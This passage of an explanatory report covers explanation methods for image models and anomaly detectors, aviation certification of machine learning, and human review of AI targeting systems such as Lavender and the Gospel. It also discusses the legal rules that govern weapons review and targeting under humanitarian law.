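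They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and hit rate and equals 1 for a perfect detector:

F1 = 2 × precision × hit rate / (precision + hit rate)

The detector's average F1 was 0.92. LRP showed that the detector's scores came largely from pixels in the defects, but that a noticeable part came from the background. To find out why, the researchers added a step that converts each image into patterns of coarse and fine detail and back. The step leaves the detector's score unchanged but lets LRP divide that score among levels of detail. The background contributions came mostly from the finest detail, which had nothing to do with defects.

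The researchers then changed the program that shrinks photographs before the detector receives them. The original program kept some pixels and discarded the rest, which left the image slightly jagged. The new one also smoothed the image, which improved picture quality. The detector's F1 fell to 0.80, and its miss rate rose from 4% to 26%. Smoothing had removed fine detail that contributed to every score, so all the scores dropped and many defective products fell below the threshold.

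| Detector | F1, original shrinking | F1, improved shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| Squared differences (the main detector) | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Absolute differences | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Fourth powers of differences | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| PatchCore, a more advanced detector | 0.92 | 0.85 |

The first three rows differ only in how the detector adds up differences between pixels. Raising the differences to a higher power gives more weight to the few large ones, which tend to lie in the defect, and less to the many small ones in the background. An inspector who saw only the middle column would have chosen absolute differences, the version that later failed worst.

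Monitoring could have caught this, because a chart of the scores would have shown a shift on the first day. But a manager who watched only the number of flags might have concluded that the factory was making fewer faulty products.

The researchers had met the same effect in their 2020 study of three types of anomaly detector. There they used images in which people had marked the pixels that were really abnormal, and defined a Clever Hans score:

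Clever Hans score = detection accuracy − explanation accuracy

Detection accuracy is the chance, in percent, that an abnormal image scores higher than a normal one. Explanation accuracy measures how well the pixels behind the score match those marked as abnormal. The Clever Hans score is detection accuracy minus explanation accuracy. One detector reached a detection accuracy of 96.4 on toothbrushes with a Clever Hans score of 76.0, so its explanation accuracy was only about 20. Another detected abnormal bottles well, but when a bottle had a large contamination in the middle, the score came from fine details near the edge.

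Low explanation accuracy does not always mean that a detector relied on the wrong features. In one test, the inside of a handwritten digit had turned from white to black, and a detector responded only to the outline. This lowered its score, though the outline had changed too. Still, the bottle example is hard to defend, and Kauffmann and colleagues argue that such faults come from the structure of each type of detector, not from accidents in the data. For instance, the detector that scored images by how densely training images surround them measured little more than distance from the average image, because all distances become similar when there are thousands of pixels. Averaging several detectors gave better results than using them individually, because their weaknesses partly cancelled out.

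### Repairs

In the later study, the researchers used the explanations to repair two kinds of model. For CLIP, they removed the parts of an early layer that responded most strongly to text. After this repair, accuracy on trucks was 85.2% on the original pictures and 85.0% with a logo on every picture, compared with 80.5% before. For the factory detectors, they blurred every image slightly before scoring it. With the blur, the main detector had an F1 of 0.94 with the original method of shrinking images and 0.93 with the improved method. PatchCore's scores were 0.97 and 0.96.

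The results are impressive for such simple changes, but the researchers tested each repair against the weakness they had already found. They did not report a repair for the X-ray classifier. A repair can also remove something that another user needs. A version of CLIP that ignores text would suit someone sorting trucks but not someone looking for a company's name on the trucks' doors, and blurring could hide a hairline crack in a product that was not among the five.

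Kauffmann and colleagues recommend repairing the pretrained model, because otherwise every developer who builds on it must find and fix the same flaw. A police force or army that buys a finished product may not be able to alter the underlying model, or even know which one it is. Because retraining is expensive, a model with a known flaw can remain in use for a long time.

*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, 2025) continues this work on medical images and reports finding and reducing shortcuts in several types of image model across four medical datasets. A tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration checks datasets before training for hidden patterns that a model might exploit, according to ICT&Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI*.

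### Explanations that mislead

Explanations may themselves be wrong. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned settings of image networks with random ones and found that some popular explanation methods still produced much the same picture. Those methods were evidently showing the outlines of the image more than the workings of the network. In 2019, Dombrowski and colleagues showed that small, almost invisible changes to an image could drastically alter the explanations produced by LRP and other methods while leaving the network's answer nearly the same.

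The truck experiment suggests that a sensible response to the objection is to treat an explanation as a hypothesis and test it. BiLRP indicated that CLIP relied on a logo, the researchers changed the logos, and accuracy fell as expected. If they had published only the coloured lines between patches, the objection would be much stronger. The same kind of check is possible without labels. If an explanation attributes an anomaly score to length of stay, an analyst can change the length of stay in the record and see whether the score drops.

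Both the International Committee of the Red Cross and the US defence department have named explainability as a factor in the responsible use of autonomous weapons. In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, Wood (2024) accepts that explanations help engineers design systems and diagnose faults, but thinks that even accurate ones matter much less to the soldiers who use the systems. Soldiers mainly need to know when a system will work and when it won't, which they can learn through training, much as a handler learns to work with a military dog. An explanation might even do harm by making them think a system is less likely to make mistakes.

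Wood's argument is strongest for systems that give their users feedback. A crew on a training range can see whether a missile hit the intended radar. An analyst who receives a list of unusual drivers may never learn which of them were smugglers, so the analyst learns little from experience about when to trust the list. Because the analyst has less other evidence, explanations are more valuable but also more dangerous. If "unusual because of repeated short stays" sounds convincing but is irrelevant to smuggling, nothing in the analyst's daily work will reveal the mistake.

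### Declared conditions and frozen models in aviation

Aviation regulators have responded to the shortage of evidence by restricting what they will approve. Aviation software receives an assurance level based on how serious a failure would be, from A, for failures that could be catastrophic, down through B, C and D. In a concept paper of March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) said it would at first accept supervised learning only at level C or below. It would accept unsupervised learning, which the paper covered for the first time, only at level D.

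Its reason was that some methods of demonstrating safety, particularly generalisation bounds, are less mature for unsupervised learning. A generalisation bound is a margin of error, like the one Hoeffding's inequality gives for a test on labelled data. Without labels, an applicant has no measured error rate to apply the bound to.

Applicants must also declare an operational domain, the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work. Engineers can trace each line of ordinary aviation software to a requirement, but they cannot do this for a learned model, so the latest draft of the concept paper uses the declared domain as a "proxy", according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an explanatory essay. An inspector then asks whether the system was inside its domain when it produced an output, and what evidence covers that part of the domain. In a paper for a conference of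 aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants what the system should not be used for and how they will detect changes in the data after deployment.

The quality of a domain depends on how well the people who write it understand which conditions matter. The factory's engineers could have listed lighting, camera angle and type of product without thinking of the program that shrinks the pictures. An explanation showing that the detector relied on fine detail would have shown the engineers that they needed to add image processing to the list. This use of explanations does not depend on users' trust. Different teams may also write very different domains for the same task. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) presents a method that produced a more detailed domain for an airborne collision avoidance system than earlier attempts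 had.

SAE International and EUROCAE are writing an industry standard, and its first version will be narrower than EASA's guidance. According to slides on the standard, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), that version will cover only supervised models that finish learning before deployment, up to level C. The two bodies exclude learning in service to limit risk. They treat a deployed model as ordinary software, which is either correct and qualified or neither.

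In August 2025 the standards bodies were working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* working group page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A second version is to cover more techniques, such as reinforcement learning.

In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that cover both supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Public comments closed in March 2026, and the agency had yet to publish its responses when AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* appeared. In June 2026 it also released a third version of its concept paper for comment. EASA (2026) lists reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation among the additions, but not models that keep learning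 in service. Reinforcement learning does not require this, since developers can freeze the trained model like any other. An applicant therefore has draft rules for certifying an unsupervised model, but very little for certifying one that updates itself.

### A military comparison

The US defence department shares aviation's caution about models that change. Its directive on autonomous weapons, reissued in January 2023, requires a weapon to be tested again if machine learning alters how it operates, to confirm that it is still safe and works as intended. The directive also requires testing in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt, which a declared domain does not provide. Unlike weather, which does not react to an aircraft's landing system, smugglers may change their habits once they learn what gets drivers stopped, and an enemy may repaint its trucks.

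However, the directive sets no separate standard for unsupervised learning, and it applies to weapons. A program that groups phone records or ranks travellers for an analyst is not a weapon, even if the analyst's list later reaches people who choose targets. EASA would ask for evidence about such a model before the model could advise a pilot on anything that affects safety.

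## Human review of machine-generated suspects and targets

A ranked list of phone users or travellers harms nobody until someone acts on it, so armies and police forces usually require a person to approve each name. The protection this gives depends on what the reviewer can find out before approving a name.

### What a reviewer can check

| Output | What the reviewer can examine | What remains unconfirmed |
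|---|---|---|
| Face match | The two photographs | Whether the person has done anything wrong |
| Vehicle marked in an aerial image | The image | Who is in the vehicle |
| Suspicion score | The records behind the score, such as membership of a chat group | Whether the person belongs to the sought network |
| Outlier flag | The record of the unusual trips | Why the person made them |

A reviewer who sees that a face match shows two different people, or that a bus is marked as a tank, can reject the output at once. With a score or an outlier flag, the reviewer can only check whether the inputs are correct. An officer who looks up driver H will find that H does make four trips a month and stay 14 hours. This can easily feel like confirmation, though it is no evidence of smuggling. To learn whether H is a courier, the officer has to search the car or find a witness, which amounts to a new investigation.

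People also make many mistakes when comparing faces. In 2015 David White and colleagues tested people on lists of candidates that face recognition software had selected from a passport database. Participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces, and passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. Specially trained examiners did 20 percentage points better, so selecting and training reviewers well can make this kind of review more reliable. The researchers could measure this difference because they knew who was in each photograph.

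Even a correct face match establishes only who a person is. A December 2024 Washington Post investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, describes how Israeli soldiers compared photographs of people in their homes in Gaza with stored images of Hamas members. One soldier said the matches appeared accurate, but some of his colleagues worried that nobody had confirmed these people were still active members.

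### How Lavender finds people

The stored images were in the database of Lavender, a system that estimates how likely a resident of Gaza is to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), published jointly with the Hebrew outlet Local Call, revealed the system. The article relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. They said Lavender draws on surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gives almost everyone a score from 1 to 100.

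The best evidence about the method is a talk given at Tel Aviv University in February 2023 by a colonel who headed the AI centre of Unit 8200. *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander*, published by Israel Defense, reports that he described a system that locates dangerous people from a list of "previously incriminated people", and that it took seconds to do what had once taken hundreds of investigators weeks. His slides, which +972 Magazine obtained, show a program that learns the features of known Hamas operatives and rates other Palestinians by how closely they match.

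Human Rights Watch identifies the technique in the talk as positive-unlabelled learning and believes the tool was either Lavender or another based on the same technology. This inference is reasonable because the training data, scores and purpose match what the officers later described.

However, the organisation wrongly describes the training data as a mixture of "labeled (positive) and unlabeled (negative)" cases. Unlabelled people are not known to be civilians. In Gaza they must have included many of the militants the army was looking for, since a senior officer told +972 Magazine that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war. Such data therefore cannot be used to measure a false positive rate, because they contain no confirmed civilians. The known operatives were also probably more senior than the people the army wanted to find.

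Some legal commentators describe Lavender in ways that don't fit the colonel's account well. A post for the Lieber Institute, which studies the law of war at West Point, calls it supervised learning. Elliott's *Expedient or Reckless?* describes a model in which people specify the attributes of a Hamas member and the computer finds everyone who has them. The type of system affects human review, because a reviewer could check written criteria one by one but may not even know which patterns a trained model relies on.

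A source who had worked with Lavender's data scientists told +972 Magazine that they used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data as positive examples. A system trained this way will tend to give high scores to other people who communicate like civil defence workers, and a reviewer who only confirms the resemblance will approve them.

The colonel also said that his unit had updated its system about 150 times during the 11-day operation in Gaza in 2021, or about 14 times a day. It is unclear from published accounts of the talk whether these updates changed the model or only added data. If they changed the model, any test of it would have been out of date within a day.

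### Twenty seconds and 37,000 names

At its peak, Lavender marked about 37,000 people as potential targets, according to the officers. One officer, whom +972 Magazine calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each name and considered himself no more than a "stamp of approval". He mostly checked that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings.

Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. The NZ Herald reports that vetting a recommendation took between three minutes and five hours, and that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre early in the war. The table shows how long each soldier would have needed if they had shared the names equally.

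| Time per name | Total hours | Hours for each of 300 soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | 0.7 |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 | 6 |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 | 62 |
| 5 hours | 185,000 | 617 |

The soldiers had other work, not all of them were analysts, and the army may not have put all 37,000 names forward for approval. Still, half an hour of review per name, split among them, would have taken each soldier about a week and a half. If these figures are roughly right, staff numbers alone do not explain the 20-second check, which was a choice about the pace of the bombing.

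Listening for a male voice also could not catch the most common kind of error. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff had manually checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved sweeping use of the list. If the other 10% were errors, and the same rate held for all 37,000 names, 3,700 people were wrongly listed. Random sampling was the right method, but with a sample of 300 names, the margin of error would put the total anywhere from roughly 2,400 to 5,000.

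A better reason to doubt the figure is B.'s statement that officers lowered the threshold for attacks on days without enough targets. A lower threshold adds people whom the system rates as less likely to be militants, so a sample taken at a strict threshold is a poor guide to how accurate a longer list is.

The size of the list also casts doubt on the 90% figure. If 90% of the names were right, the list contained 33,300 genuine members. But The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) reports that prewar American and Israeli estimates put Hamas's military wing at only 25,000 to 30,000 people. Members of Islamic Jihad could account for some of the difference, and the estimates may have been too low. The staff who checked the sample may also have counted any affiliation with Hamas, including civilian jobs, as correct. The reports don't specify what evidence the staff used. If they relied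 on the same phone records as the system, they could have repeated its mistakes.

Even if precision really were 90%, it would depend heavily on the large share of militants in Gaza's population. Wrongly flagging 3,700 of some 2.3 million residents is a false positive rate of 0.16%, close to that of one version of the NSA's courier model. If there were a tenth as many militants, the same error rates would give a precision of about 47%.

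### The military's account and the disputed reports

The Israeli military denies most of this. In a statement published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it denies using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It describes Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people the army may attack, and says analysts must examine each target independently. On a page first published in June 2024 and last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) again presents its tools as support for analysts and notes that the media reports relied on unidentified sources.

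The denial about prediction appears to contradict the colonel's talk, unless he was describing another system. The claim about independent examination could be consistent with the officers' accounts, because officers may skip a check that a directive requires.

Outsiders cannot confirm how the Israeli military uses these systems. Fortune (2024) said it could not verify the officers' accounts. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, says that people without full access to the systems cannot verify such accounts, although it judges that Israel used the systems more for speed than for accuracy. The Lieber Institute's legal analysis, *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024), acknowledges that its author has no first-hand knowledge of how the military uses the systems.

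Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, go further and call reports that reviews lasted seconds "likely incorrect". They cite the Washington Post investigation, which supports them only in part. It describes longer reviews, but it also reports that the army reduced the required number of human-derived sources from two to one at the start of the war, that some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions, and that at times the only check was that the target was male. The most likely explanation is that practice varied between units and weeks.

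Elliott similarly thinks the military describes how the process should work, while the unnamed officers describe what happened under pressure. He cites Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the military, who says lawyers and commanders sometimes reject targets that a machine has proposed. But Elliott doubts that legal review could keep up. In the first 100 hours of bombing, the air force struck 3,600 targets, or 36 an hour. He estimates that perhaps ten lawyers were on duty at a time, so each had about 17 minutes per target. That could be enough time to review a clear file on a known rocket site, but hardly enough to decide from phone records whether someone is a militant.

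In a published reply, a former military lawyer named Cox objects to Elliott's reliance on unnamed sources and argues that not every target needs a lawyer's review. Cox also gives some evidence that review can save lives. He took part in thousands of reviews late in the American war in Afghanistan and says his objections several times prevented a strike that would have killed civilians.

### The Gospel

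Lavender marks people, whereas a related Israeli system, the Gospel, recommends buildings and other structures as targets. According to the NZ Herald, the Gospel combines hundreds of predictive algorithms that search satellite images, intercepted messages and social networks. Human Rights Watch thinks the Gospel probably uses positive-unlabelled learning too, but there is less evidence for this than for Lavender.

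Some machine-generated recommendations are easier to check than a suspicion score. If image recognition finds signs of a buried rocket launcher, an analyst can look at the photographs and compare them with older ones. If a system recommends bombing a suspected militant's home, the analyst can confirm that the house exists and that the suspect lives there, but the recommendation still depends on the earlier judgment that he is a militant.

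Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts had produced 50 targets a year in Gaza before the Gospel, and that the system produced 100 a day. At that rate, the army would have needed about 730 times as much review time to spend as long on each target as before.

The military told the Washington Post that its tools had, if anything, reduced harm to civilians and made the process more accurate. Testing this would require comparing similar strikes with and without the tools, and the military has published no such comparison. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early American use of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm. Civilian harm increased after the AI was introduced, though the timing alone does not show that AI was the cause.

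### Experiments on following bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies. A person may act on wrong advice, or fail to act because the system raised no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from the enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they tried to identify ten more aircraft from partly hidden pictures, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, which was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested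 or still in testing.

In Horowitz and Kahn's study, participants changed 23% of their answers. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance that they changed an answer was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

Changing an answer on an AI's advice can also be the right decision when people can judge whether to take the advice. Among people who had done badly in practice, those who knew little about AI corrected a mistake in about 50% of the changes it prompted and introduced one in the rest, while those who knew most corrected a mistake in nearly 70%.

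In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to check the advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. These are percentages of all trials in those rounds, including those in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the civilians.

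Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference. But the cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% of answers right in practice, against 52% for the civilians, who did little better than chance and so had good reason to accept advice. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, though five practice rounds are only a rough measure of skill. The civilians also took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets.

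The study's other main result is less convincing. It reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and concludes that people undervalue good advice far more often than they follow bad advice. However, the researchers counted a rejection whenever a participant did not switch answers. Four of the nine equally likely conditions involved AI advice, so 702 people with five easy rounds each should produce about 1,560 trials with AI advice, close to the reported total of 1,592. The count therefore seems to include trials in which the participant was already right and the AI agreed, where keeping the same answer does not indicate distrust.

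The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-judged trust. It would be in service, if the description were true, but in the experiment the description did not indicate how accurate the adviser was. Israeli officers who heard that Lavender was 90% accurate similarly had to accept the figure without verifying it.

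The officers also had a harder task than the cadets, who could recall the shape of the aircraft's tail, because a score has no visible feature that would expose a mistake. Good past performance may make reviewers even less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. This fits B.'s account that the officers stopped making fuller checks once they saw that Lavender was usually right.

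Giving a person the final decision does not guarantee a better one, because people can rely too much on an automated system or wrongly overrule it. In 2003, errors in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people, and crews' habit of relying on the automatic settings made the accidents more likely, according to Horowitz and Kahn. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian and that the crew overruled the system.

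### Conditions for review that counts

A reviewer improves a list only if they reject wrong names more often than right ones. The table shows how three kinds of review would change a list of 37,000 names, of which 3,700 are wrong.

| Reviewer | Names refused | Wrong names approved | Share of approved names that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everyone | 0 | 3,700 | 10% |
| Refuses one name in ten at random | 3,700 | 3,330 | 10% |
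| Refuses 80% of wrong names and 10% of right ones | 6,290 | 740 | 2.4% |

The second reviewer rejects thousands of people without making the list any more accurate. The third needs information that separates militants from other people and comes from somewhere other than the data behind the score. If Lavender flags a man because of his phone, the phone's location, its contacts and the voice on the line may all come from someone else using it. A witness who knows the man by sight could reveal the mistake. This is why the Israeli military's earlier practice of requiring two independent sources was valuable.

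Reviewers also need time to obtain that evidence. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The pressure comes partly from the smaller staff that makes these systems attractive. Kahn and colleagues report that, with the Maven system, an American unit of 20 people matched the targeting performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. If both handle the same number of targets, each person in the smaller unit has a hundred times as many to examine. A commander can preserve time for review by limiting the number of names to what the staff can investigate, instead of lowering the threshold when targets run out.

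Having time to review a machine's choice is of little use to someone who cannot reject it. Officers told +972 Magazine that they had to treat Lavender's choices much like orders, while superiors shouted at them for more targets. The NZ Herald reports that Unit 8200 had earlier removed several leaders it considered resistant to AI, and that the emphasis on technology had weakened a culture in which junior analysts could warn senior commanders directly. An analyst who expects to be punished for slowing the process has little real authority, regardless of the directive. Cox, by contrast, describes commanders who brought their legal doubts to him.

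Records make it possible to check whether human review works. They should include which system flagged the suspect or target, the score and threshold, what other evidence the reviewer examined, how long the review took, and the reason for each approval or refusal. In Israel, senior commanders reading daily intelligence reports could not tell whether a finding came from an algorithm or from human sources, according to the NZ Herald, so they might have mistaken two outputs of the same software for independent confirmation. Police records have a similar gap when officers conceal the federal tip that led to a traffic stop.

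The number of refusals alone is not enough to judge a reviewer, as the second reviewer in the table shows. Somebody has to investigate a random sample of both approved and refused names. Supervisors could also test how often reviewers catch errors by planting files they know to be wrong, as the red team did in DARPA's search for insider threats. They would have to withdraw these files before anyone acted on them.

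When police analysts in Cambridge, Massachusetts, checked the burglary series produced by Series Finder, they rejected some of the crimes it had added and accepted others they had missed themselves. This kind of review could improve a system's output. The analysts had details of each crime to compare, and no one needed their answer within seconds.

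## Rules on predictability for weapons and targeting systems

People who plan and approve attacks have legal duties whether or not a machine helped them choose the target. Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty of international humanitarian law (IHL, the law of armed conflict), sets out many of these duties. The United States, Israel and Turkey are not parties to the protocol, though customary law binds them to its central rules. Those rules do not mention machine learning of any kind. But to comply with several of them, a commander must foresee, at least roughly, what an attack will do.

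### Distinction, precautions and proportionality

The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only military objectives. The protocol also forbids weapons whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. Testing a supervised recogniser on labelled pictures is directly relevant to this duty. Suppose a drone searches an area for mobile rocket launchers and attacks whatever it recognises as one. In tests, it found 95% of launchers and mistook one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a launcher. The last column shows what would happen if a later update raised the false positive rate to one in 100.

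| Area | Launchers | Civilian vehicles | Launchers attacked | Civilian vehicles attacked, as tested | Civilian vehicles attacked, after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | 20 | 30 | 19 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| Edge of a town | 20 | 20,000 | 19 | 20 | 200 |

In the desert, the drone would wrongly attack about one civilian vehicle every 33 missions. Near the town, more than half of its attacks would hit civilian vehicles, so no commander could lawfully send it there. The commander needs the test's error rate and a rough count of the traffic to see this difference beforehand.

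An anomaly detector may flag a vehicle as among the most unusual 0.1% in a province, but this doesn't give the probability that the vehicle is military. The protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, so the flag could justify sending someone to look at the vehicle but not attacking it.

The rules on precautions in attack require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* stresses that this duty applies to the specific person or object, not a category. Rocket launchers are military objectives, but someone must still establish that the object a sensor has detected is a launcher and not a civilian vehicle. Sari (2026), a legal scholar, divides verification into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and identifying the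 individual target. Test results help with the reliability assessment before a mission. Because the individual target is unknown until the weapon detects something, Sari concludes that nobody can complete verification when the weapon is activated. People and machines could share the remaining steps, but how much of the legal assessment a machine may take over is disputed.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Suppose a strike on a suspected militant would also kill two civilian neighbours. If the identification has a 90% chance of being right, the expected number of civilian deaths is 2.1, including the 10% chance that the suspect is a civilian. At 50%, it rises to 2.5 and the expected advantage falls by almost half, so an error in identification affects both sides of the comparison. The law gives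 no formula for weighing the two, and an identification with a 50% chance of being right would fail the duty to verify anyway. With an outlier score or a positive-unlabelled model whose base rate is unknown, the commander has no sound probability to use in the comparison.

A self-updating system makes all three duties harder to meet, because the commander's evidence comes from an earlier version. The protocol also requires attackers to call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. They can't do this if they have no way to communicate with the weapon after launch.

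### When a changed weapon needs a new review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. They must do this while they are studying, developing, acquiring or adopting it, so reviewers have to predict how it will behave. For a frozen supervised model, they can rely on tests on labelled data and the conditions in which engineers ran them. For a frozen clustering model, they have the groups it found and, at best, a small sample of investigated cases. If a model updates itself in the field, soldiers may never use the version that was reviewed.

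The article does not mention software updates. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a negotiating draft from the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, partly addresses them by calling for a review of any modification that has "a significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. Stop Killer Robots, an alliance of campaign groups, asked negotiators to delete "significant" because states could interpret it permissively.

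The word "significant" is also hard to apply to learned models, because engineers often can't tell whether a change is significant until they have tested it. Retraining a truck recogniser on 500 new pictures might alter three answers in a million or make it mistake ambulances for troop carriers. Lowering a threshold doesn't alter the model but can greatly change its effects, so it should count as a modification under this wording. Moving an unchanged weapon to another region could change its error rates just as much but would probably not count, which leaves civilians dependent on the commander's precautions.

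A state can hardly review every version of a model that is updated daily. If each nightly update had an independent 1% chance of seriously worsening a recogniser, the chance of this happening at least once in 90 nights would be about 60%. The state could instead review the update procedure once, specify which parts of the model may change, and require each version to pass a fixed test before use. The US Food and Drug Administration already lets makers of medical devices obtain approval for planned changes to their models in this way. The test cases would have to be kept secret from the engineers who retrain the model, and the scheme would work only for weapons that update in steps, not for those that adjust themselves during a mission.

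### Can limits on use control a learning weapon?

In 2013 the military lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher argued that an autonomous weapon that can't tell civilians from soldiers is not unlawful in itself, because a commander could use it where there are no civilians, such as in a remote desert or on the high seas. The same reasoning applies to a weapon that learns. If the drone in the example is limited to five attacks, it can't hit more than five civilian vehicles, whatever it has learned. The December 2025 draft lists such limits on types of target, duration, area and number of attacks.

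Such limits cap the total harm but not the share of attacks that hit the wrong target. Near the town, about 2.6 of the five attacks would on average hit civilian vehicles with the tested model, and 4.6 after the update. A cap on harm can help a commander with proportionality, which concerns total expected harm, but the rule of distinction does not permit even a few attacks on unverified targets. The argument for relying on limits is therefore strong where hardly any civilians are present but weak in a town.

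The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a special role in promoting humanitarian law, has called since 2021 for a ban on autonomous weapons whose design or use prevents people from sufficiently understanding, predicting and explaining their effects. On this view, fencing off the area is not enough if users don't know what will trigger an attack inside it. Stop Killer Robots similarly holds that people can adequately understand a system's effects only if the system is predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

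In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC also asks for autonomous weapons to be restricted to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. This restriction would make supervised systems considerably more predictable, because a label such as "tank" stays correct over time. A civilian bus becomes a military objective while it carries soldiers and is protected again once they get off, so the label "military bus" may be wrong within the hour, and a camera may not show the difference.

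It also calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, arguing that it is hard to imagine realistic combat in which they would not carry a significant risk of violating the law, including by attacking soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. A soldier's legal status can change within a second, for example when they drop a rifle to surrender, and it would be hard to collect labelled pictures of every form of surrender.

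### The US directive

The main US policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department reissued the directive on 25 January 2023 and does not appear to have revised it since. The Cove, a professional site of the Australian Army, treats it as current in its comparison of allied policies.

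The directive also requires realistic testing, and new tests after machine learning alters a weapon, so it relies mostly on evidence gathered before use. This works well when testers can define a mistake and the test resembles the battlefield. The word "appropriate" sets no minimum level of human judgment. In a paper for the Geneva talks in 2018, the US government called the term flexible and said that human judgment does not require manual control of the weapon, and that commanders can exercise it by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepts that the phrase recognises the value of human judgment but criticises the department for leaving it as unclear as in the 2012 version.

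According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the Pentagon distinguishes semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons by how much control the operator has over finding and attacking a target. These categories do not measure how well the operator can predict what the weapon will do. A semi-autonomous weapon's target recommendations could be quite unpredictable even if a person approves each one, while a fully autonomous gun that shoots down incoming missiles over open sea may be easy to predict.

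### What the Geneva text requires

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. In 2023 the parties asked a group of governmental experts to agree on "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, led the drafting. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

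The chair's draft of November 2024 covered predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, and was welcomed by Article 36 (2025), a campaign group named after the rule on weapons reviews. The December 2025 version contained none of these words. Under it, states were to ensure that the people responsible for a weapon could adequately anticipate and control its effects, and use was prohibited if effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, participants in talks in January 2026 asked for the missing terms to be restored, and one delegation wanted a ban on unpredictable systems.

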